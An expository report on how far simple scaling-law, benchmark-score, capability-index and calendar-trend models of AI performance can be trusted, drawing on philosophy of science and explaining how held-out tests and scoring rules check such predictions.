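# Where simple models of AI scaling and capability can be trusted

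## The models in use and what each one predicts

Simple mathematical models of AI performance are formulas with a few adjustable constants, which researchers use to predict how well an AI system will do before building or testing it. Some predict a system's error from the size of a planned training run, and others predict its level of skill from the date. That a formula predicts one quantity accurately doesn't mean it can predict another. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small training runs on particle-physics data and used it to predict the average error of five larger runs, at up to 113 times the computation, to within one percent. But the formula doesn't include performance on any task, so it can't be used to predict whether the larger system could take over part of a physicist's job.

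People in the field also call the trained network a "model". From here on, "model" means the formula, and "AI system" means the network whose performance it predicts.

### The quantities involved

A language model consists of a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it receives text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token, and repeats the process on more text.

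Loss is the average penalty for an AI system's guesses at the next token in text outside its training set. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score zero. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 14%, since $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$.

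Training compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it from the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so $C \approx 6ND$. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

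A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. MMLU, a common example, is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, scored by the share of right answers. Researchers call such tests downstream tasks because they involve something people want done, rather than the next-token prediction that models are trained on. A benchmark score is an average over one particular set of questions and gives little evidence of how a system's abilities generalise beyond the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes this complaint about evaluation practice in general.

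### Four kinds of model

The power law for loss takes the number of parameters and training tokens and returns the loss at the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues found that, given enough data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, again and again over many doublings. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version that is now standard:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

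$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. To find the five constants, researchers train many systems of different sizes (Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400) and choose the values that best fit the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, redid that fit on 240 data points read off a published chart. They got $E = 1.8172$, with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for the parameter term and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the token term.

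With these constants and 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives the following values.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.53 | 0.713 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.13 | 0.314 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.96 | 0.138 |

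Each row uses 100 times the compute of the row above it, and each time the loss above the floor shrinks to 44% of its previous value. That constant ratio makes the relation a power law. If $y = kx^{-a}$, then $\log y = \log k - a \log x$, which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-a$. On logarithmic axes, the last column of the table therefore falls on a straight line against compute, with a slope of about −0.18 here. The raw loss bends towards 1.82, so anyone who wants the straight line has to estimate the floor first. The absolute gains also shrink, from 0.40 for the first hundredfold increase in compute to 0.18 for the next. The exponents can differ between experimental regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes the power law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

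Developers want to know scores as well as losses, and for that a power law alone works poorly, partly because a score has a bottom and a top. The usual remedy is a curve from loss to task score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, do it in two steps. They first use a power law to predict the "task loss", meaning the system's loss on the correct answers to one benchmark's questions. They then convert task loss into accuracy with a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts flat, climbs and flattens again:

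$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score a system gets by guessing, $a + b$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint of the climb, and $k$ sets the steepness (it is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). With invented constants for a test with four options per question ($b = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$, $L_0 = 1$, $k = -5$), accuracy rises from 26% to 34%, 63%, 91% and 99% as task loss falls from 1.8 to 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Each step cuts the loss by 0.4, but the first and last steps each add about 8 points while the middle two each add about 29. A steady improvement in loss can therefore look like little progress on a benchmark, then a jump, then little progress again. Other researchers skip the intermediate loss and use the curve to relate training compute directly to the score.

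Both of these models describe systems that one developer trains in much the same way. Comparing systems from different developers, which have often sat different tests, calls for a single capability score. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to a large table of published benchmark results:

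$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of AI system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The fit estimates all of these numbers together from the table of scores, without using compute or dates. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4 the formula would give them 17%, 59% and 93%. The units are arbitrary, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes in this way, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The model assumes that one number can sum up what a system can do. Ho and colleagues say this is false but adopt it for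 simplicity, to see how well it works.

A trend over calendar time leaves the training run out altogether. Its inputs are past release dates and some measure of capability, and its output is either the expected value at a later date or the date at which the measure should cross a chosen line. The simplest version is an exponential,

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/T}$$

where $H_0$ is today's value and $T$ is the doubling time. The best-known example uses the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year and by about 380 in five years.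 An exponential is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, whereas a power law needs both axes to be. The more important difference lies in what the inputs mean. A developer can choose $N$ and $D$, and changing them changes the loss. Nobody chooses the date, and the passing of months does not improve an AI system. A calendar trend works for as long as whatever drives it (money, chips, better methods) keeps arriving at about the old pace, and the formula contains none of those things.

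### Good fits and good predictions

All four models have constants that must be fitted to data, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. In the invented four-option test, as task loss falls from 1.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, the curve gives 45%, 53%, 63%, 72% and 80%. A straight line from the first of these points to the last passes within about one percentage point of the rest. At a loss of 0.6, the line gives 97%, while the curve gives 91%; at 0.4, the line gives an impossible 114%. The lower end of a logistic curve can also mislead because it is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend to time horizons, because when the data cover only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in them produce very different ceilings.

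Real training data have the same ambiguity. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct solutions. Both curves fit well over the fitted range. Their predictions diverged beyond it, and which one did better depended on the training run and the benchmark. A straight line can also fail within the observed range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, although METR's standard calculation assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task time.

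A formula can closely fit the results used to set its constants and still predict other results poorly. Only results left out of the fit can show whether the formula captures a regularity or just matches the points it was given. Bhagia and colleagues report both kinds of error for their power law for task loss. On the small systems used in the fit, the average error was 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. On two much larger systems outside the fit, it was 5.2% and 6.6%. Those predictions may still be accurate enough for planning, but their errors are several times larger than a reader would expect from the fitting error alone.

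### Who uses them

Developers use the power law to decide how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. They usually know the budget beforehand (so many chips for so many weeks), but, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, it is typically feasible to train the largest systems only once, so developers can't find the best split by trial at full size. Gopher, an earlier system, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. With the Besiroglu constants, the power law predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better on a wide range of benchmarks. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, more than 7% above Gopher. The power law can rank the two designs, but it doesn't predict how much a 0.03 difference in loss will change an exam score.

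Developers also use task-score curves for smaller choices, such as which mixture of data to train on. Bhagia and colleagues' small systems used about 1% of the compute of the two large ones they were meant to predict. Such savings matter more than they used to. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a system.

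Evaluators can use capability scores to decide where to spend limited testing time. A benchmark can't distinguish between current systems if they all score near 0% or near 100%, and capability scores help estimate which benchmarks those will be before anyone runs them. They also help identify results that are unusual for a given system. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score implied, which they took as weak evidence that its developer had concentrated on code.

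*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two ways to forecast dates from models like these. One is to extend a trend in benchmark scores or time horizons. The other is to project how much compute developers will have and work out when it will reach a reference level, such as an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. Both are often used to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the review defines mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. None of the four formulas includes a term for general intelligence, and the review calls its relationship to measurable quantities such as loss or benchmark scores unclear. When METR published its trend in 2025, many readers assumed such a link and took the trend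 to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* rejected that reading because the tasks were tidy, self-contained and mostly about software.

| Model | Inputs | Output | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law for loss | Parameters and training tokens, or training compute | Loss at the end of training | Developers dividing a compute budget and comparing designs |
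| Curve to a task score | Loss or training compute | Score on one benchmark | Developers choosing data and methods from small runs |
| Single capability score | Scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks | One number per AI system, plus the difficulty and slope of each benchmark | Evaluators comparing systems and choosing tests |
| Trend over calendar time | Release dates and a capability measure | Expected value at a later date, or the date of crossing a threshold | Forecasters estimating when a capability will arrive |

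## Stating what the model is trusted to predict

If a loss curve has correctly predicted the loss of ten training runs, a developer has good reason to trust it on an eleventh of the same kind. It's much less clear whether those ten successes support a forecast of exam scores, or of which jobs AI systems will do. Economists and philosophers of science have long argued over when, in general, a model's success in predicting one outcome gives reason to trust it on another.

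### False assumptions and accurate predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) defended economists against the complaint that their theories rest on unrealistic assumptions. He replied that assumptions are never realistic and need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which we can judge only by whether the theory predicts accurately. Ho and colleagues take much the same approach when they use a single capability score despite its false assumption.

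Friedman's main example is the formula for a falling body, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $s$ is the distance fallen, $t$ the time and $g$ about 32 feet per second per second. Physicists can derive it for a vacuum, where air pressure is zero. Air at sea level presses with about 15 pounds per square inch, yet the formula is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, though far off for a feather. The only way to tell whether 15 is "close to zero" for a given object is to try the formula on it. Friedman concluded that a statement of where the formula works, and how large its errors are, is part of the hypothesis.

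Friedman thinks that a theory's success in one use should raise confidence in another somewhat, depending on how closely related the two uses are. He says that if a theory correctly predicts when firms will adopt a certain pricing system, it doesn't follow that it can predict whether prosecutors will find evidence of a conspiracy among those firms. This is sensible, but it leaves us to judge how related two uses are, because he offers no measure beyond experience with similar cases.

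Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, objects to Friedman's limits on which predictions count. Surveys had suggested that managers don't make decisions as economic theory describes. Friedman dismissed the surveys because the theory wasn't meant to explain how managers think, but Hausman regards them as tests of the theory's predictions, just like data on prices. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), an essay on the dispute, lays out Hausman's comparison with buying a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably. A buyer who could test it on every future journey would have no reason to open the hood. Since no buyer can run all those tests, the state of the engine is evidence about how the car will drive. Similarly, people need a theory most where they don't already know whether its predictions are right, and there its assumptions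 are some of the best evidence they have.

Hausman's argument seems right to me for any new case, provided that the person checking the assumptions also knows how each departure from them affects the result. Another of Friedman's examples, a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, shows why. The air is thinner there than at street level, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth, yet the formula does worse. It predicts that the ball will take 25 seconds to fall the first 10,000 feet and will then be moving at 800 feet per second, while a ball dropped 64 feet from a roof reaches only 64 feet per second. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so at 12.5 times the speed it would be about 156 times as large in equally dense air, and the thinner air offsets only a small part of that. Someone who checked only the air pressure would have trusted the formula in the wrong place.

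Examining the basis of a loss curve's prediction means comparing the planned training run with the runs used to fit the curve. The developer may have changed the mixture of text, the design of the network or the way of choosing settings. Any such change is a reason for caution, though nobody can tell from a list of changes alone how they will affect the loss.

### Agreement with past data

Past accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can prove that a simulation of groundwater, climate or rock chemistry is true. These systems are open, meaning that things outside the model can change the result and the modeller knows the inputs only incompletely. Even a model that matches observations may be false, because other models could match them too,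 or because two of its errors could cancel each other.

The formula behind the previous section's table of predicted losses has a floor of 1.82. A power law with a floor of 1.70 and a gentler slope, for example, can match it at both 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Between those sizes, the two curves differ by at most about 0.008, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. At 100 billion parameters, the original formula predicts 1.955 and the alternative predicts 1.924. That gap of 0.03 is as large as the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, but data from the smaller systems might not show which curve is more accurate.

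Oreskes and colleagues give two further reasons why a model that matches the past can fail later. Small errors in the inputs may have no visible effect over the years covered by the data but a large effect over a longer period, and the system itself may change. They cite a review of five groundwater studies in which researchers returned years later to compare a model's forecasts with what had happened. All five models had matched past data well, but none predicted accurately. The result gives no failure rate for models in general, because there were only five cases and Oreskes and colleagues don't say how large an error counted as inaccurate.

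The argument about verification is sound but proves less than its wording suggests. It applies to every scientific claim about the world, including Newton's laws for bridges, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two forecasts deserves more trust. Rykiel (1996) describes a literature on ecological models in which some authors call validation essential, others call it impossible, and others hold that tests can only show a model to be invalid. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model can be confirmed by degrees. More observations support a model better, and observations of different kinds support it better still. If a curve will be used for training runs that vary in size and text mixture, ten accurate predictions for nearly identical runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten spread across different sizes and mixtures.

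### Adequacy for purpose

If a model can't be true in every respect, a tester needs another standard. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker, writing mainly about climate models, proposes adequacy for purpose, where a test provides evidence about whether a model is good enough for a particular use. That depends on what the model describes, who will use it, by what method and in what circumstances. A formula that predicts every loss 0.05 too low is adequate for choosing between two designs, because the error cancels when the developer subtracts one prediction from the other. It wouldn't be good enough for promising a customer a particular loss.

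This standard fits Friedman's examples well. Friedman says that economists can treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors for some problems but can't treat even wheat farmers that way for others. But the standard can become too easy to pass. Oreskes and colleagues discuss a proposal to relax a performance criterion when uncertain data make the original one unattainable, so long as the new one is acceptable for the problem. They ask who decides what is acceptable. They also question calling a nuclear-waste model adequate because it can be used to show compliance with regulations, since the regulations might be inadequate.

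Both are serious objections to choosing the purpose after seeing the errors. Someone who sees a curve miss by six points can always find a use for which that error is acceptable. Writing down the purpose and the tolerated error beforehand prevents this. The purpose may still not be sensible, but other people can see it and object.

### When people act on the prediction

Some relations change because people use them. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of policy forecasting, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. He argued that the constants in an economic model summarise how people behave under existing policies. When a government changes its policy, people revise their expectations and behave differently, so the constants change too. In the standard example, unemployment has tended to be low when inflation is high, so a government might accept more inflation to create jobs.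 But once workers and firms expect higher prices, they build them into wages and contracts, and the gain in employment can disappear.

The critique applies to some models in this report more than others. Publishing a loss curve doesn't change how training works, so if a developer repeats the same recipe at a larger size, the curve can fail for many reasons, but not because people reacted to the forecast. A capability score is more exposed to the critique. If a regulator used the Epoch Capabilities Index to decide which AI systems need extra safety checks, developers would have a reason to keep their scores below the threshold, and a given score might no longer mean what it did before the rule. A calendar trend is exposed too, because a forecast of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds progress up or prompt restrictions that slow it down.

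Lucas's argument doesn't give the size or speed of the reaction. Forecasters can often ignore the reaction when making a prediction about next month that few people will read. For a threshold written into law, they should expect the relation to shift and plan to re-estimate it.

### Hooke's law and scaling laws

Hooke's law says that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch: $F = kx$, where $x$ is the stretch and $k$ measures stiffness. No real spring obeys it exactly, and engineers use it all the time. They can do so safely because physicists know why it works for small stretches. Near the position where a spring rests, its stored energy has a minimum, and almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. A parabola in energy gives a straight line in force. The next term in the expansion gives the first correction:

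$$F \approx kx - cx^2$$

The error of Hooke's law, as a share of $kx$, is then $cx/k$, which grows in proportion to the stretch. With invented constants $k = 100$ newtons per metre and $c = 50$ newtons per square metre, the error is 0.5% at 1 centimetre and 5% at 10 centimetres. An engineer who can tolerate a 1% error can use the law up to 2 centimetres. Metal springs also have an elastic limit, beyond which layers of atoms slip past one another and the spring doesn't return to its old shape. Engineers can measure that limit on a sample of the same metal, without breaking the spring they want to use.

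Hooke's law comes with a domain of validity, meaning the outcomes, ranges and conditions for which its predictions are accurate enough for a stated use. To give a scaling law a similar domain, we would have to explain why loss falls as a power of model size and data, derive the exponent from something measurable before training, and find the next term in the formula. We would also need a quantity like the elastic limit that a developer could measure on small systems to find the size at which the power law stops working.

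No such account is generally accepted. Theorists have proposed explanations for the exponent, but in practice developers still estimate it from training runs. Developers can use the floor $E$ in the loss formula to work out how the gains shrink if the formula holds, but not to predict when the formula will fail. They know of some things that can cause trouble, such as running out of fresh text or training becoming unstable at larger sizes. These are reasons for caution, but nobody has a correction term that turns them into an expected error for a planned run.

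A scaling law can be useful without a theory to explain it. People used springs long before they knew about atoms, and they found the limits by stretching springs until they failed. But without a theory, the evidence for extrapolation, or predicting outside the range of the fitted data, has to come mostly from earlier extrapolations over similar distances.

### The written claim

A claim that someone can test has six parts, and its author should write all of them down before looking at the results.

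- The outcome is the exact quantity to predict, with the method for measuring it. "Loss on these 10,000 documents" is an outcome, and "capability" isn't.
- The range gives the values of the inputs, or the dates, over which the prediction should hold.
- The population says which AI systems the claim covers: one developer's, or everybody's.
- The conditions held fixed are the things that must not change, such as the mixture of training text or the tools a system may use in a test.
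- The tolerated error is the largest miss that would still leave the prediction useful, and how often a larger miss is acceptable.
- The intended decision is what somebody will do differently because of the prediction.

The decision comes last in the list, but it should determine how much error is tolerated. Friedman suggests two ways to judge that a theory doesn't work. One is to compare its accuracy with that of an otherwise equally acceptable rival, and the other is to weigh the gain from a better but more expensive theory against its cost. Both apply to AI. A sophisticated curve adds nothing if assuming that the next system will score the same as the last one gives equally good predictions. If a developer can halve the error by paying for one more medium-sized run, the value of that run depends on how bad a wrong decision would be.

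### One curve and four claims

Suppose a developer fits the loss formula to systems with up to 10 billion parameters and gets the Besiroglu constants. People could use that one curve to support four claims. The tolerances in the claims below are invented.

| | Loss claim | Exam claim | Rival-systems claim | Hiring claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Loss on a fixed set of unseen documents | Accuracy on a named science exam | Accuracy on the same exam | Share of a company's data-analysis requests completed to its standard |
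| Range | Up to 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens | Up to 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens | Up to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | The year 2028 |
| Population | The developer's own systems | The developer's own systems | Systems from any developer | The best system the company can buy |
| Conditions held fixed | Text mixture, network design, tuning method | The same, plus exam instructions and scoring | Exam instructions and scoring | Types of request, tools, amount of human checking |
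| Tolerated error | 0.01 | 3 percentage points | 5 points for nine systems in ten | 10 points |
| Decision | Whether to pay for the large run | Whether to plan a tutoring product | Which systems to put through an expensive safety test | Whether to hire more analysts |

The loss claim depends on the assumption that the fitted floor and slopes still hold after a hundredfold increase in compute. Its tolerance is only 0.01 because small errors in loss correspond to large differences in compute. On this curve, a miss of about 0.02, or 1% of a loss of 1.96, is equivalent to losing half the planned compute, and a miss of 0.01 is equivalent to losing about a third.

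For the exam claim, the developer must also assume that the relation between loss and exam accuracy in small systems continues in the large one. Even if it does, a small error in predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score, depending on where the large system falls on the S-curve. On the invented four-option test from the previous section, an error of 0.05 in task loss changes the predicted score by nearly 5 points around the middle of the curve but by only about 0.3 points near the top.

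The rival-systems claim also requires that systems trained on other text, by other methods, share the same relation between compute, loss and accuracy. Their losses per token can't be compared directly if their developers split text into tokens differently. If one developer's software splits a document into 20% fewer tokens, a system that assigns the document the same probability will have a 25% higher loss per token. Later stages of training can also raise exam scores without improving next-token prediction.

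The hiring claim depends on different kinds of assumptions. One is that exam accuracy predicts how well a system handles the company's requests, which needs evidence from actual work. Another is that developers will have built and priced a suitable system by 2028. The Lucas critique also applies, because the mix of requests behind the original estimate will change if analysts start sending the easy ones to an AI system and keep the difficult ones.

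Suppose a forecaster gives the loss assumption a 90% chance of holding, the exam assumption 80%, the one about rival systems 70% and those about hiring 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.5$, or about 25%. If many more successful loss predictions raised the first figure to 100%, the total would rise only to 28%. A good study linking exam scores to the company's work could raise it much further. The chance that the company will be able to automate the requests could be higher than 25%, because AI systems might become good at data analysis even if the exam curve breaks.

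## Designing the held-out test

A held-out case is a result kept out of the fit to check the formula, and some cases are much easier to predict than others. The developer in the previous example fitted a loss curve to systems with up to 10 billion parameters and wants to use it at 100 billion. Holding out a few of the smaller runs would test the curve only between sizes it already covers. The held-out cases should differ from the fitted ones in the same way the planned run does, and by as much as the developer's budget allows.

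### Ways to split the data

The simplest method is to hold out results at random. Most of them will be close to results used in the fit, so a pass shows that the formula can fill gaps in a range already covered. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) proposed a loss formula for training that repeats the same data many times, and fitted it and several rivals to nine sets of training runs. They tested the formulas by holding out a random fifth of the results at a time, and also ran a harder test that held out roughly the tenth with the most training compute. The table compares their formula with an earlier one for repeated data on two of the sets. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight because each miss is squared before averaging.

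| Training runs | Held-out results | Bryant and Liu's formula | Earlier formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small systems trained on short stories | Random fifth | 8% | 9% |
| Small systems trained on short stories | Most compute | 20% | 8% |
| Chinchilla runs | Random fifth | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Chinchilla runs | Most compute | 0.8% | 1.9% |

On both sets, the random test favoured the formula that did worse on the runs that used the most compute. The evidence from the random test was weak each time (8% and 9% are close, and most of the 2.8% came from one bad fifth of the data), but a developer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong formula both times. A random split is also a problem for the short-story data because its 300 results come from only 30 training runs, each measured at ten stopping points. Nearly every held-out result therefore has others from the same run in the data used to fit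 the formula.

A split by scale holds out the largest runs. Passing this test supports extrapolation over about the distance tested, which is often short. In the longest-range test that Bryant and Liu report, seven held-out runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fitted data. That is little evidence about a hundredfold jump. A developer can test such a jump at smaller sizes by fitting the curve to systems with up to 1 billion parameters and predicting one with 10 billion. At 20 training tokens per parameter, this tenfold increase in parameters takes a hundred times as much compute.

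Testing a claim about rival developers' systems requires splitting the data by developer. The tester leaves out every system from one developer, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the omitted systems' results, and repeats this for each developer. Accurate predictions are evidence that the relation holds when training text and network design change. Systems from the same family share much of their training, so 100 systems from eight developers are closer to eight independent cases than to 100. There may be even fewer than eight, because developers copy one another's methods.

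A backtest splits the data by release date. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the formula only to what people knew then, and scores it on what came afterwards. The forecaster also has to use a formula chosen before that date and the benchmark scores as they stood then, because organisations sometimes revise scores. Systems released in the same test period share the same conditions of investment and chip supply, so one period is roughly one case, even if it includes many systems. Forecasters can get more cases from leaderboard data by rolling the date forward and repeating the test.

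When splitting by task, evaluators can hold out random questions from a benchmark to test whether the formula predicts more questions of the same kind. They can cross-validate time horizons this way, by leaving out tasks. Holding out a whole benchmark instead tests whether the formula works for another subject or format. Neither test would be enough for the company deciding whether to hire analysts, which would have to hold out some of its own requests.

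Most real uses of a formula differ from the data it was fitted to in several ways at once. For example, testing a forecast for a larger system from a new developer requires held-out cases that are both larger than the systems in the fit and from developers outside it. A formula can pass separate tests on larger systems and on new developers and still fail when both change together.

### One law under three splits

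Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, tested a single formula with several splits. A dense retriever is a search system that converts each query and each passage of text into a list of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers best match the query's. Fu and Zhan trained 35 of them, combining five sizes of BERT, a small language model, with seven data budgets from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage. They went over the same pairs repeatedly and recorded the lowest loss that each system reached on a fixed evaluation set. Loss here measures how badly a system picks out the right passage from among wrong ones. Their formula is

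$$L(N,U) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}\,U^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that store the vocabulary) and $U$ is the number of different training pairs. The fit to all 35 runs gave $A = 100.28$, $\alpha = 0.161$ and $\beta = 0.206$. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.206}$, or about 0.87, whatever the size of the system.

For each size, Fu and Zhan removed all seven runs at that size, refitted the formula to the other 28 and predicted the missing seven. They then did the same for each data budget. In the corner test, they fitted the formula only to runs at the three smallest sizes with at most 80,000 pairs, and predicted the runs at the two largest sizes with 160,000 and 320,000 pairs.

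| Held-out runs | Runs predicted | Mean relative error | Largest relative error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system size at a time | 35 | 3.28% | 9.95% | 0.047 |
| One data budget at a time | 35 | 2.77% | 9.36% | 0.041 |
| Largest corner, from the smallest runs | 4 | 4.45% | 5.67% | 0.021 |

Leaving out a size or a budget mostly tests interpolation, since three of the five sizes and five of the seven budgets lie between others. The corner test requires extrapolation in both directions, and its mean relative error is the highest of the three. Its largest error is lower, but with only four runs there were fewer chances for a large one.

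The root-mean-square errors in the last column can easily mislead, because losses in the corner are small. Losses range from 0.375 to 1.936 across the whole grid, and the formula puts the four corner runs between about 0.39 and 0.54. A 4% miss on a loss of 0.45 is a much smaller absolute error than a 4% miss on 1.9. As a result, the corner looks like the easiest test, and the formula seems to predict it better than the runs used to fit it, where the error was 0.035.

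The corner test extends to 6.5 times as many parameters and four times as much data as the runs used to fit the formula, so it supports extrapolating roughly that far. Under this formula, a 4.45% difference in loss is equivalent to changing the amount of data by about 23%, which would matter to someone paying people to label the pairs.

### Scoring point predictions

Absolute error suits a claim such as "within 0.01 of the predicted loss". Relative error is better when the outcomes cover a wide range, as they do in dense retrieval. Both measures work poorly for test scores near 100%. If the prediction is 98% and the result is 99%, the absolute error is one point and the relative error is about 1%, but the system makes half as many mistakes as predicted. When the mistakes matter, it is better to score the prediction on the error rate.

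Each error also needs a naive baseline, which is the error of a very simple rule, such as "no change", on the same cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A forecast that missed by 5 points would barely have beaten "no change" on the first benchmark, where that rule misses by 6 points, but would have been excellent on the second, where the rule misses by 57.

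Where scores have been rising steadily, a straight line is a harder rule to beat, but it can't hold for long. On SWE-bench Pro, extending the rise of about 7 points a month gives a score above 100% within three months.

The dense-retrieval formula easily beats a "no change" baseline, which predicts that all four corner runs will have the same loss as the largest run in the small grid. Those predictions would be about 53% too high on average, using the formula's own values as a stand-in for the measured losses. A rival formula would be a more demanding baseline. Fu and Zhan fitted two other formulas to the full grid, including an additive one like Chinchilla's, but they give held-out errors only for their own, so it's unclear how much of its success in the corner depends on its particular form.

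Repeated training runs don't give identical results, which also limits how accurate any formula can be. Fu and Zhan varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, for one of the two sizes in the corner. At the two largest data budgets, the lowest loss had a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.010. The corner error of 0.021 is at least twice that, so most of it probably comes from the formula.

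### Scoring probabilities and intervals

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a system will pass a threshold. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, while reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. Without the squaring, the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters could improve their expected score by overstating their confidence.

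The obvious check on a predicted range is its coverage, the share of held-out results that fall inside it, which should match the stated share. A small test measures coverage poorly. If 90% intervals really cover 90% of results, all four results in a test like the corner test will fall inside them about 66% of the time, assuming the results are independent. If the intervals really cover only 70%, all four will still fall inside about 24% of the time.

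Coverage alone also rewards vagueness, because a wide enough interval always contains the result. The interval score, where lower is better, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside. Suppose one forecaster predicts a loss between 1.90 and 2.02 and another predicts 1.95 to 1.97. If the result is 1.96, they score 0.12 and 0.02. If it is 1.98, the wide interval still scores 0.12, but the narrow one scores $0.02 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.22$.

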